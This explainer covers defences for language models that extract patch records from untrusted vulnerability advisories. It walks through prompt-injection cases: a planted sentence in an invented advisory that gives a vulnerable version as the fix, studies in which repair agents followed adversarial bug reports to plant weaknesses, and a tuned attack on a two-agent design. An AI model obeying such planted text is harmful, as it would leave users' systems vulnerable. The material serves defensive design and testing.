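# Extracting structured records from untrusted vulnerability text with language models: schema validation, bounded retries and failing closed

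## Why is vulnerability text untrusted, and why let a model read it?

Vulnerability text is prose about a software flaw. Its four common forms are a software maker's advisory about its own product, a flaw's description in a public catalog, a scanning tool's report, and a user's bug report. Security teams have to use this text to decide which machines to patch and how soon. Some now have a large language model do the first part of that work, which is to read the text and return a short structured record for other software to act on.

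A patching system needs a record of only a few facts: the package name, the versions that contain the flaw, the version that fixes it, a severity and a weakness type. The severity is usually a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The weakness type is usually a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of kinds of programming error.

acme-yaml is an invented library that programs use to read configuration files. According to its advisory, versions 2.0.0 to 2.3.4 contain a flaw and version 2.3.5 fixes it. Somebody has added a sentence to the advisory to tell automated readers to record 2.3.1 as the fix. A patching system that followed this instruction would move machines from older vulnerable versions to 2.3.1, which is also vulnerable, and would wrongly treat machines already on 2.3.1 to 2.3.4 as safe.

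### Who gets to write it

The public catalog is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, which the MITRE corporation maintains with US government sponsorship. MITRE and authorized organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers. According to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), every entry must have a description, which the person who reported the flaw may supply.

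How carefully that description is checked varies a lot. According to the Oracle engineer Coopersmith in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (2026), MITRE and most other CNAs that handle code they did not write trust the requester to have verified a claim, because they often lack the money or software to reproduce it.

Coopersmith was commenting on a week in late July 2026 when a newly created GitHub repository published dozens of advisories, several of them about the database engine SQLite. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, checked six of the SQLite claims for the security firm JFrog by compiling the named releases and running the advisories' own demonstration code against them, and nothing crashed. One advisory cited line 3555 of a file that is 2,706 lines long, and another described a function that did not yet exist in the named release. After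 a broader audit, Berger judged 54 of the account's 55 advisories to be complete fabrications. The missing code is enough to show fabrication, but the evidence that a language model wrote the advisories is weaker because it rests on a detection tool.

By then the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) listed the six entries with scores between 7.5 and 9.8, and the software company Red Hat had briefly given one of them the maximum score of 10. MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch on July 31. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, wrote that such entries would most easily fool AI agents that fix bugs. Berger similarly worried that an agent might look for the nonexistent function and write a patch for it.

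The other kinds of vulnerability text are no better guarded:

- Advisories need only a repository, and anyone can open one. Maintainers on GitHub can also ask the company for a CVE identifier when they publish. GitHub issued 2,903 CVE records in 2025, up 35% on the year before, by the count in GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*.
- Bug reports come in through public forms. Requiring a login does little, as Przymus, Happe and Cito argue in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk in Language Model-Based Automated Program Repair* (2026), because attackers can create false identities or buy them.
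- Scanner reports look safer, because a commercial product prints them. But scanners draw on the same public databases, and Berger warns that a plausible fake can pass through those databases into the scanners that companies run. An outsider's words then arrive under a trusted product's name.

### Why teams want a model to read it

Until recently, a security team could skip much of this prose because analysts at NIST, which runs the NVD, read it first. They used to aim to "enrich" every CVE. They followed the references, searched for other public material, assigned a CWE number and a CVSS score, and wrote a machine-readable list of the affected products and versions. A second experienced analyst checked the result before publication.

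That policy ended on April 15, 2026, when NIST (2026) announced that it would enrich only CVEs that meet certain criteria. There are three, set out in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026):

- The CVE is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of flaws already in use by attackers, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps.
- The CVE affects software that the federal government uses.
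- The CVE affects critical software as Executive Order 14028 defines it, such as operating systems, hypervisors and identity management systems.

NIST still lists every other CVE, but as lowest priority, with no date for enrichment. It gave the backlog from before March 2026 the same status. NIST concedes that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws and invites users to request enrichment by email. A flaw in a small library like acme-yaml would probably meet none of the three criteria unless a federal agency used the library or attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

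The reason to let a model read vulnerability text is its volume. CVE submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025. NIST's analysts enriched almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a security conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Disclosures in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, as Abdullahi reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026). At their 2025 pace, the analysts would enrich fewer than half of those.

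NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score where the CNA has already supplied one. Berger notes that virtually anyone can propose a score through MITRE's public form, so a score in the NVD may now appear without independent review.

So whoever runs the software has to read the text, and ordinary parsing code is poorly suited to this because advisories describe affected versions in different ways. One gives a version range, another says "all 2.x releases before 2.3.5", and a third names only the release with the fix. Language models handle this variation well enough to be useful, though their accuracy is a separate question. Some CVE entries have their product and version fields filled in, and a team can read those without a model. But the submitter may have filled in those fields too, and some in the SQLite batch contained only "n/a".

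NIST has also begun work on an AI agent workflow to help its analysts, according to the announcement for its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026). In August it asked for public comment on modernizing the database for AI, as Poireault reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (2026). OpenCVE, a service that tracks CVEs, has described a working pipeline in which a model proposes the vendor and product for each new entry, ordinary code looks for the closest known name by fuzzy string matching, and a person can review the match. If no known name scores above a threshold (85 by default), the pipeline uses the model's own suggestion. An outside check would matter most in that case, but the human reviewer is the only one left.

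### Prompt injection

False reports can fool even careful human readers, but a language model may also follow instructions contained in the text it reads. The model receives its operator's instructions and that text as one stream of words, and nothing in the stream forces it to treat the text only as data.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) define prompt injection as an adversary putting instructions into the content a model processes, so that the model departs from its intended behavior. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form and a vulnerable program runs them.

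The extra sentence in the acme-yaml advisory is a mild example. A human analyst would find it odd and ignore it. A model might ignore such sentences too, perhaps nearly always, but the team cannot predict which advisory will be the exception.

Developers can train models to resist such instructions, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think helps but doesn't guarantee safety. They are also wary of asking a person to confirm every sensitive action, because tired reviewers approve unsafe ones. Another defense is a filter, in which a second model reads the text first and discards anything suspicious. Two studies of automated repair agents show how well this works. A repair agent is a model with tools that reads a bug report and changes the project's code to fix the bug.

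Przymus and colleagues generated 51 adversarial bug reports for isolated copies of five well-known Python projects, including Django and pip. They gave each report to SWE-agent, then a leading repair agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Some reports were meant only to waste computing time and reviewers' attention, while others were meant to plant a weakness or undo an earlier security fix. The agent wrote a patch for every report. Two security experts reviewed the patches and found that 46 (90%) did what the attacker wanted, including 13 of the 14 meant to undo a fix. Most of the patches (35 of 51) caused no new failures in the projects' own tests.

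The best filter in that study was a general-purpose model, OpenAI's o4-mini, with a short prompt asking whether the report looked suspicious. It caught 24 of the 51 reports (47%). The best of the models built specifically as guards caught five, and several caught none. When asked for a structured verdict instead of plain text, o4-mini caught only 18. A difference of six reports is weak evidence, but the other model tested this way also dropped, from 12 to 10.

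The costs favor the attacker as well. A malicious report cost about $0.0003 to generate, the o4-mini check about $0.0027, and a run of the repair agent about $0.87. An attacker can generate nearly 3,000 reports for the price of one repair run.

Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, ran a larger study, with 750 adversarial issues based on 150 real repair tasks. Their criterion for a successful attack was also stricter, requiring the patch to contain the planted weakness and pass the project's tests. Attacks succeeded 51.7% of the time on average across three models, ranging from 48.5% for the most resistant model to 54.0% for the least resistant.

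Trad and colleagues then tried the 206 issues that had fooled all three models on a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5. It produced working patches containing the weakness in 85.4% of cases. They suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions so well. That could be right, but this test can't establish it, because they ran Opus only on issues that had already fooled the other three models.

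Models did poorly as judges here too. Four models, asked with little guidance whether an issue was adversarial, were right 44.5% of the time on average, worse than a coin toss. Giving them a list of warning signs raised the average to 62.3%. Adding the finished patch and the output of code-scanning tools raised it to 65.9%, with the best single judge reaching 75.8%. Trad and colleagues examined 600 misses and found that the most common reason by far (359 cases) was that the judge mistook the malicious request for part of an ordinary bug fix or feature.

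The exact rates will become outdated, since neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026. Trad and colleagues had also screened their issues for effectiveness beforehand. Filters missed attacks because a well-made malicious report resembles a legitimate one, and that seems less likely to change. Both teams tested only agents in which the same model read the stranger's text and changed the code. Their results are evidence against that design, but they don't show how well an agent that separated the two jobs would do.

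### Separating the reader from the actor

The proposal to separate them is older than both studies. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection*, assumed that nobody would soon fix prompt injection inside the models, and proposed using two models to build assistants safely anyway. The privileged model has the tools and takes input only from trusted sources. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text, has no tools, and is "expected to have the potential to go rogue at any moment".

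A controller, which is regular software, sits between the two models. It must never pass the quarantined model's free text to the privileged model, because that text could carry the attack. Instead, the controller stores the text under a variable name, and the privileged model works with the name. It can tell the controller to show a variable's contents to the user without reading them itself.

Record extraction depends on the one exception Willison allowed. If code can verify the quarantined model's answer, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories, the controller may check the answer and pass it on.

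Two years later, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues generalized the idea. They argue that once a model has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The dual-model pattern is one of six designs they describe. A simpler design, which they call map-reduce, uses a separate model for each document and lets it return only something tightly constrained, such as a yes or no, or a number in a format that code can check. In their example, the models sort files into invoices and everything else. An attacker who controls one of the files can do no more than get that file marked as an invoice.

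That remaining influence is a nuisance for an accounts department, but it is more serious for patching. The separation keeps the sentence in the acme-yaml advisory away from anything that can run a command or install software, but it does not stop the quarantined model from writing 2.3.1 in a version-number field.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes software harder to build, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged side undoes the protection. In 2025 he added a note that Google DeepMind researchers had found a potential flaw in it and designed a more evolved system. In that kind of design, a model writes the whole program of actions before any untrusted text arrives. An attacker then can't control which actions happen but can still influence some of the data in them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a poisoned calendar entry, which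 could change the wording of an email that the program sends.

Extraction is an easier case than the personal assistants Willison had in mind, because the task never changes and the output is a few short fields. The privileged component, which has the power to change systems, doesn't have to be a model. It can be a plain script that opens upgrade requests, as long as it never receives the advisory.

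### From advisory to record

What crosses from the quarantined model to the acting component is a record in JSON, a plain-text data format that almost every programming language can read. A JSON object is a set of named fields with their values, between braces. If the acme-yaml advisory also rates the flaw as high and describes it as unsafe deserialization (turning file contents into live program objects without checking them), a correct record might look like this:

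```json
{
  "package": "acme-yaml",
  "affected_from": "2.0.0",
  "affected_to": "2.3.4",
  "fixed_version": "2.3.5",
  "severity": "high",
  "weakness": "CWE-502"
}
```

A schema is a machine-readable statement of the fields, types and values that such a record may contain. The schema for this record might require all six fields, forbid any others, and limit severity to one of four words. Stricter types allow less of the untrusted text to pass into the record.

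A validator is ordinary code that compares a record with the schema and accepts or rejects it. It can also run cross-field checks, which are rules that relate one field to another. It doesn't use a language model, so persuasive text can't change how it applies its rules.

Suppose the planted sentence works on the first attempt. The advisory then goes through the pipeline like this:

1. Read. The controller gives the quarantined model the advisory, the task and the schema. The model has no tools and can only return output for checking.
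2. Generate. The model returns a record with 2.3.1 as the fixed version.
3. Validate. Every field is present and 2.3.1 is a well-formed version number, so the record fits the schema. But a cross-field check requires the fixed version to lie above every affected one, and 2.3.1 is lower than 2.3.4. The validator rejects the record.
4. Retry. The controller asks the model again, up to a fixed maximum number of attempts called the retry budget.
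5. Accept or escalate. If a later attempt gives 2.3.5 and passes, the controller sends the record, without the advisory, to the acting component. If the budget runs out first, the pipeline fails closed: it withholds permission to act, logs the item, and either blocks it or drops it to a lower autonomy level, where a person must approve more of what happens next.

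## What should the schema let through?

The schema determines how much untrusted text can reach the acting component, the program or model that can change systems. The six-field acme-yaml record allows too much because its package name and version numbers are strings, and a JSON string can hold any text. If the schema requires only a string, a quarantined model that obeyed a planted sentence could return a paragraph of instructions as the fixed version, and the validator would accept it. The schema should replace nearly every string with a number or a choice from a fixed list.

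### Types with no room for instructions

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026) turned this remedy into a general rule in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. The quarantined model may pass on only integers, floating-point numbers, booleans and enums (one choice from a fixed list of strings). They argue that a command needs some free text, which numbers and booleans don't contain. An enum does contain text, but the designer vetted every option beforehand, so an attacker can influence which option the model picks but can't add one.

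A record can hold several such values, in objects or arrays. Jacob and colleagues cap arrays at a small length to prevent what they call decoding attacks. They don't describe one, but presumably a long array of integers could spell out a sentence in character codes. The codes 73, 103, 110, 111, 114 and 101 spell "Ignore", and a privileged language model might well decode them.

One huge integer could do the same, since 1,000 digits have room for about 500 characters of text. JSON allows numbers of any size and precision, and JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas, adds no limit of its own, as Wright, Andrews and Hutton note in *JSON Schema Validation* (2022). So the schema has to set a minimum and a maximum to keep an integer from containing a command. Decimal places need a limit too. A CVSS score, which has one decimal place, is easier to control as a whole number of tenths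 from 0 to 100.

The schema's types matter even if a plain script acts on the records. Prompt injection doesn't work on a script, but a script that pastes a string into a shell command has the same weakness as a web form open to SQL injection.

### The acme-yaml schema

The model chooses the `package` field from a list of the team's installed packages, which the controller copies into the schema before each call. If the field were a free string, an attacker could name a package they had published, and the acting component might install it. With the list, the worst possible answer is the wrong installed package. The list ends with "not_listed" because many advisories concern software that the team doesn't run.

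Each version is three integers from 0 to 999, so 2.3.5 becomes major 2, minor 3, patch 5. Comparing versions as integers also avoids a common bug, since "2.3.10" sorts before "2.3.9" as text. Some real version numbers don't fit, such as the date-based 2026.11.1 or the test release 2.3.5-rc1. A team whose packages use date-based versions needs a higher maximum for the first integer, and one that handles test releases needs an extra enum for the kind of release.

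The `severity` field allows four words and "not_stated". The CWE list has hundreds of entries, but `weakness` needs only the ones the team handles differently from the rest, plus "other" and "not_stated".

"not_stated" and "not_listed" are abstention values, which the model can return when the text doesn't contain what the schema asks for. Without them, a required field pushes the model to invent an answer. Making the field optional works less well, because a missing field could mean either that the advisory omitted the information or that the model skipped it. The `fixed_version` field also allows "no_fix", for advisories stating that no fix exists yet. The team would respond differently to the two answers, perhaps switching the library off after "no_fix" and looking for the missing version after "not_stated".

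Letting the model abstain creates a security risk. The cross-field check caught 2.3.1 by comparing it with the last affected version. If planted text also gets the model to answer "not_stated" for that version, the check has nothing to compare 2.3.1 with. The controller should therefore never allow an automatic upgrade on a record with a missing version, even though the record is valid.

That leaves the prose summary, the only free text in the schema:

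```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "required": [
    "package", "affected_from", "affected_to",
    "fixed_version", "severity", "weakness", "summary"
  ],
  "properties": {
    "package": {
      "enum": ["acme-yaml", "acme-http", "acme-log", "not_listed"]
    },
    "affected_from": {
      "anyOf": [
        { "$ref": "#/$defs/version" },
        { "enum": ["not_stated"] }
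      ]
    },
    "affected_to": {
      "anyOf": [
        { "$ref": "#/$defs/version" },
        { "enum": ["not_stated"] }
      ]
    },
    "fixed_version": {
      "anyOf": [
        { "$ref": "#/$defs/version" },
        { "enum": ["no_fix", "not_stated"] }
      ]
    },
    "severity": {
      "enum": ["low", "medium", "high", "critical", "not_stated"]
    },
    "weakness": {
      "enum": [
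        "CWE-22", "CWE-78", "CWE-79", "CWE-89",
        "CWE-502", "CWE-787", "other", "not_stated"
      ]
    },
    "summary": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 600 }
  },
  "$defs": {
    "part": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 999 },
    "version": {
      "type": "object",
      "additionalProperties": false,
      "required": ["major", "minor", "patch"],
      "properties": {
        "major": { "$ref": "#/$defs/part" },
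        "minor": { "$ref": "#/$defs/part" },
        "patch": { "$ref": "#/$defs/part" }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `$defs` block holds definitions that the schema reuses through `$ref`, and `anyOf` accepts a value that matches at least one of the listed schemas. A production copy should name its version of JSON Schema in a `$schema` line, because without one the behavior depends on the validator.

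The acting component never receives the summary itself. Once the record has passed, the controller replaces the text with a handle of its own making, as in Willison's proposal. This makes the summary an opaque value, which the acting component can pass on, for example to a ticketing system, but can't read. For an honest advisory, the acting component would receive this:

```json
{
  "package": "acme-yaml",
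  "affected_from": { "major": 2, "minor": 0, "patch": 0 },
  "affected_to": { "major": 2, "minor": 3, "patch": 4 },
  "fixed_version": { "major": 2, "minor": 3, "patch": 5 },
  "severity": "high",
  "weakness": "CWE-502",
  "summary": "text_0412"
}
```

### How much each field can carry

A field with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits of information. Each extra bit doubles the number of different messages an attacker could send through it.

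| Content | Possible values | Bits (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| A boolean | 2 | 1 |
| Severity | 5 | 2.3 |
| Weakness type | 8 | 3 |
| Package, from an inventory of 1,000 | 1,001 | 10 |
| One version, as three numbers from 0 to 999 | 1 billion | 30 |
| 200 printable characters | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,300 |

The last row is calculated for text made of the 95 printable ASCII characters, at about 6.6 bits each. With an inventory of 1,000 packages, the acting component can read about 105 bits from an acme-yaml record, as much as 16 characters of free text would hold. The three versions account for 90 of those bits. The attacker can use the bits only to pick versions and list items, not to write text.

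Some advisories give several affected ranges, such as one in the 1.x series and one in the 2.x series. Each range takes about 60 bits, so an array of up to four ranges would take up to about 240 bits. An array with no maximum length could carry any amount of data.

Limiting a field to fewer bits leaves less room for instructions, but it doesn't make the value true. A version field that can hold 2.3.5 can also hold 2.3.1, so a wrong version can pass validation. Even a one-bit field can do harm if it wrongly records whether a flaw is urgent.

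### Defaults that let text back in

Several lines of the schema may look redundant. They are necessary because JSON Schema accepts whatever a schema doesn't forbid. The core specification, JSON Schema (2022), and its companion by Wright and colleagues contain six defaults that can undo a careful design:

- Undeclared fields are valid. Without `"additionalProperties": false`, the quarantined model could add a field called `note` with any text in it, and the record would still pass. The version object needs its own copy of the line, because the rule covers only the object in which it stands.
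- Declared fields are optional. Leaving out `required` has the same effect as requiring nothing, so an empty pair of braces would be a valid record.
- A rule for one type ignores values of every other type. `"maximum": 999` restricts numbers, but unless `"type": "integer"` stands beside it, a string of any length passes.
- Patterns match substrings. The `pattern` keyword takes a regular expression, a formula for matching text. The expression `[0-9]+\.[0-9]+\.[0-9]+` accepts "2.3.5, but install 2.3.1 first", because a version number occurs somewhere in it. The expression has to begin with `^` and end with `$` to cover the whole string.
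- The `format` keyword, which describes things like dates and email addresses, may check nothing. In the standard setup, validators must leave this check off by default, and even after a user turns it on they may accept everything. Wright and colleagues recommend that the application do such checks itself.
- Validators should treat a keyword they don't recognize as an annotation, which rejects nothing. Someone who misspells `additionalProperties` therefore removes the protection, quite possibly without any error message.

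The "integer" type also accepts any number whose fractional part is zero, so a patch number of 5.0 is valid. Careless code could then turn 2.3.5 into "2.3.5.0".

Another problem arises when a team splits its schema into reusable pieces and joins them with `allOf`. The `additionalProperties` keyword recognizes only fields declared in the same schema object, so setting it to false rejects fields declared in the other pieces. Deleting the line removes the error but opens the record to any text. A better solution is `unevaluatedProperties`, which also recognizes fields declared in the other pieces. JSON Schema's *release notes* (2019) list it as new in that year's edition.

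These defaults look likely to last. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), an August draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, keeps undeclared fields valid, patterns unanchored and format checks off by default. It also describes validation as working without looking up data elsewhere in the record, so a rule such as "the fixed version must be higher than every affected one" needs separate code.

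The best protection against these mistakes is a set of test records that must fail validation. One might have an extra field, another a string in place of a patch number, and another a patch number of 1000. The team should run them through the real validator whenever anyone edits the schema.

### What the restriction costs

Jacob and colleagues tested their rule on three agents whose privileged side needs some information about the untrusted text. They compared each with an undefended agent that read the text directly. They enforced the types with the structured-output feature that most model providers offer.

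The first agent buys products in a simulated web shop, where the untrusted text is customer reviews. The quarantined model turns each review into two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees only the median of each score and the number of reviews. The attack is a review that calls the product a banned substance and tells the agent to leave the page.

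The second agent arranges meetings by email, and the attacker asked for the user's whole calendar. The quarantined model converts the other person's messages into a list of time slots from a fixed set, and the meeting description is passed along as an opaque value.

The third agent fixes bugs, and it is the closest of the three to vulnerability text because its input is a stranger's bug report. It works in four steps:

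1. A quarantined agent reads the report, explores a copy of the code and returns a record. The record has one of 52 bug categories, one of three sizes for the expected fix, and a list of suspicious code regions. Each region consists of a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug". The file number is a position in a list that ordinary code made beforehand, so the model never writes a file name.
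2. A planner that hasn't seen the report uses the record to explore a clean copy, and writes three possible plans in plain language.
3. A quarantined judge that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged agent receives the record and the chosen plan, and writes the patch on another clean copy.

The third step uses prose safely. The plans can be as detailed as needed, because untrusted text reaches them only through the record. The attacker can influence only the choice among the three plans, or about 1.6 bits.

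Jacob and colleagues ran the first two agents on GPT-4o and the third on GPT-5.2:

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks successful, undefended | Attacks successful, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The gains in the first two rows are too small to matter (the calendar agent, for example, arranged 91 meetings instead of 90), but the loss in the third row is real. The defended agent fixed 81 of 180 issues from well-known Python projects, while the undefended one fixed 123. Jacob and colleagues say the gap arises because the ordinary-language explanation in real bug reports plays a large part in finding the fix.

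The zeros follow from the design. The bug-fixing attack asked for an unrelated new file, which no combination of line numbers and categories can express. Each agent faced only one fixed attack text, so the tests mainly confirm that the implementation matched the design. They don't measure how far an attacker could mislead the agent by pointing it to the wrong file, because Jacob and colleagues treat misinformation as a separate problem. Jacob and colleagues also report that the bug-fixing schema took considerable trial and error, for which they set aside 52 other issues.

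Extraction should lose less in patching than it did in bug fixing, because most of what a patching system needs is already a version, a category or a name on a list. This is an inference from the three cases, none of which tested it.

### Getting the lost facts back

Some advisories still contain facts that don't fit any enum. The acme-yaml advisory might add that only programs calling one particular function are at risk, that version 2.3.5 can't read old configuration files, or that changing one setting removes the danger until the upgrade. In this schema, only the summary can hold such facts.

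Opaque values keep free text, such as a warning about old configuration files, for human readers. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) uses the same technique, replacing untrusted data with an ID that the trusted agent can refer to. When the acting component opens an upgrade ticket, ordinary code replaces the opaque value with the original text, and an engineer reads the warning. The acting component can't take the warning into account, so it will propose the upgrade regardless.

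Summary text that passes the schema can still harm whoever reads it later. Kim and colleagues describe an agent that emails a summary of the news, which lets whoever wrote the news put a phishing link in the email. An upgrade ticket has the same weakness, so the ticketing system should show the summary as plain text, labelled as coming from an outside source, with no clickable links. If another AI agent with tools later reads the ticket, instructions hidden in the summary could work on that agent even if they failed on the first model.

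*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) goes further with Fides, a Microsoft system that labels all data as trusted or untrusted. Fides hides untrusted text in variables, and ordinary code checks the labels against a policy before each action. A policy might allow untrusted text in a message body but require that the recipient be chosen using trusted data. A patching team could similarly allow untrusted text in a ticket but never in an install command.

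The model planning the actions can obtain unforeseen facts by querying a quarantined model about the hidden text and fixing the type of the answer. Fides ranks types by how much information they can hold, with booleans below enums and enums below strings, and adds the type to the label. A policy can then let an untrusted boolean affect an action because the attacker controls only one bit. An acting component about to upgrade acme-yaml could use such a query to check whether 2.3.5 requires changes to configuration files, even though the schema's designers didn't anticipate that question.

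However, the labels don't track the total number of bits across answers. Under Costa and colleagues' definitions, combining two booleans produces a label that still has the type "boolean". A hundred answers could therefore carry 100 bits under a label that implies one bit, so a team using this method should also cap the number of questions.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, while none succeeded against Fides with the checks. But Fides completed only 41% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the environment, compared with 70% to 99% for the ordinary agent without checks. With the same checks added, the ordinary agent completed fewer tasks than Fides, by 8 percentage points on average and by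 16 when both used o1, a stronger reasoning model.

The evaluation left out the typed answers because most of AgentDojo's tasks didn't need them. The case for letting a single bit through therefore rests on argument, with some support from Jacob and colleagues' results.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) drops fixed types. Its Safe Agent has the tools and never sees the untrusted text. The Explore Agent reads that text and follows what the Safe Agent has done so far, but it can't act. Before each step, it can send the Safe Agent a short hint in ordinary words. Code truncates or blocks any hint over a set length, and a detector model screens each hint for signs of prompt injection. The design assumes that the newest models resist short injections, so that a successful attack needs more text than a hint can hold.

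On 232 bug-fixing tasks with GPT-5.2 and hints of up to 100 characters, the pair fixed 62.5% of the bugs, compared with 61.2% for an undefended agent. The planted attacks succeeded 97.0% of the time against the undefended agent and never against the pair. When the two agents couldn't communicate, they fixed nothing. The hints avoided the 23-percentage-point loss that fixed types caused on the same benchmark with the same model, although the two teams selected different issues. Running two agents cost about twice as much as running one.

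The protection is weaker, though. On another benchmark, which covers customer-management and finance tasks, 2 of 60 ordinary attacks succeeded. Hu and colleagues also tailored an attack to their own design. They had a model refine malicious hints over 100 rounds, then added text to the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to copy a hint word for word. In a separate test of that step, the Explore Agent always copied the hint. In the full tasks, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 runs, and in 11 of those (4.7% of all runs) the Safe Agent carried out the attack.

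Hu and colleagues reran those 11 cases five times each and saw no further successes, so chance seems to play a large part. But an attacker who can submit many reports gets many chances to succeed. Hu and colleagues count any success as a security failure and offer no formal guarantee. In their tests with limits from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints made the agent more useful but also easier to attack.

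The hint channel is too wide for patching. A hundred characters is about 660 bits, more than six times the readable part of an acme-yaml record, and a new hint can arrive at every step. A hint could easily fit "Version 2.3.5 is broken; the maintainers recommend 2.3.1 for now", which looks like ordinary background information, so a detector trained or prompted to find injected commands could well let it through.

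A team that patches automatically can start with the opaque summary and see which facts engineers keep finding in it. If many upgrades turn out to need configuration changes, the team can add a field for that fact with the values "yes", "no" and "not_stated", which adds about 1.6 bits. Fides-style typed questions justify their added complexity if the acting component is itself a model and the useful questions differ between advisories. Free-text hints make sense only where a person approves every change before it takes effect.

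## How is the output generated and checked?

A schema protects a system only if code enforces it, either after the model answers or while it writes. To check afterward, a team puts the schema in the prompt, lets the quarantined model answer freely, and runs a validator on the result. To enforce the schema during writing, software uses the fact that models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and rules out every token that would break the schema. Researchers call this constrained decoding, and AI companies offer it as a "structured output" mode.

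Some programs do neither. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists "No Structured Output" first among nine poor practices in code that calls language models.

### Masking tokens in one field

The `severity` field of the acme-yaml record allows "low", "medium", "high", "critical" and "not_stated". Suppose the model has just written the field's name and an opening quotation mark. It now gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the advisory calls the flaw "severe", the probabilities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

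| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed by the schema | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| severe | 50% | no | 0% |
| high | 30% | yes | 60% |
| critical | 15% | yes | 30% |
| medium | 5% | yes | 10% |

The software that does the masking, often called a grammar engine, keeps track of where in the schema the model has got to. Here it knows that the value can begin in only five ways. It sets every other token to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to 100%. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and m(t) is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, the new probability is:

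p′(t) = m(t) p(t) / Σ m(u) p(u), summing over all tokens u

The model then picks from the remaining tokens. Once it has picked "high", the only allowed next token is the closing quotation mark. The engine computes a new mask after every token until the record is complete.

Planted text can still make "low" more likely, because masking leaves the model's preferences among the allowed words unchanged.

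Scaling up the probabilities of the allowed tokens can also turn a "don't know" into an invented answer. Suppose the advisory gives no severity, and the model puts 97% on "unknown", which isn't an allowed value, 2% on "medium" and 1% on the start of "not_stated". After masking, "medium" has a probability of 67%. The prompt should therefore list the exact abstention values the model can use.

Masking has another security drawback. Without it, a model that obeys a planted instruction may answer in prose or add a field, which the validator will detect. Masking forces the same model to produce a well-formed record, so the validator can no longer detect the attack from a formatting error.

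### What constrained decoding covers

In theory, a model under a correct mask can't complete an invalid record. But the engine must translate the schema into masks, and engines differ in how much of JSON Schema they support. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and tested six engines on most of them. Four of the engines were open source, and the other two were OpenAI's and Google's.

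One group of 1,943 schemas from GitHub had 10 to 30 fields each, which is close to the size of the acme-yaml schema. For each engine, the table gives the share of schemas it accepted and the share for which the model then produced a valid record:

| Engine | Schemas accepted | Valid records |
|---|---|---|
| None (schema in the prompt) | 100% | 65% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% |
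| llama.cpp | 85% | 75% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% |
| Gemini (Google) | 8% | 7% |

The first five rows all come from Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, a very small model, so the 65% doesn't indicate how well current models follow a schema in the prompt. The figures for OpenAI and Google date from early 2025 and are low mostly because both companies rejected most schemas upfront, which at least let the developer know that something was wrong. They usually returned a valid record for the schemas they accepted.

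An engine makes a more dangerous error when it accepts the schema but ignores part of it. Geng and colleagues tested for this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which sorts its tests into 45 categories, mostly by keyword. XGrammar allowed forbidden output at least once in 38 categories, Outlines in eight, llama.cpp in seven and Guidance in one. The suite covers keywords that few real schemas use, so these counts overstate the everyday risk. But a developer whose engine ignores `additionalProperties` would get no warning, just as with a misspelled keyword.

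Commercial structured-output modes also differ by vendor and version in how strictly they enforce a schema, according to *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), which studied schemas stated in the prompt and left those modes out. So the validator has to run on every record, however the model produced it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, similarly advises in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* treating the model as "any other user" and validating its output before it reaches backend functions.

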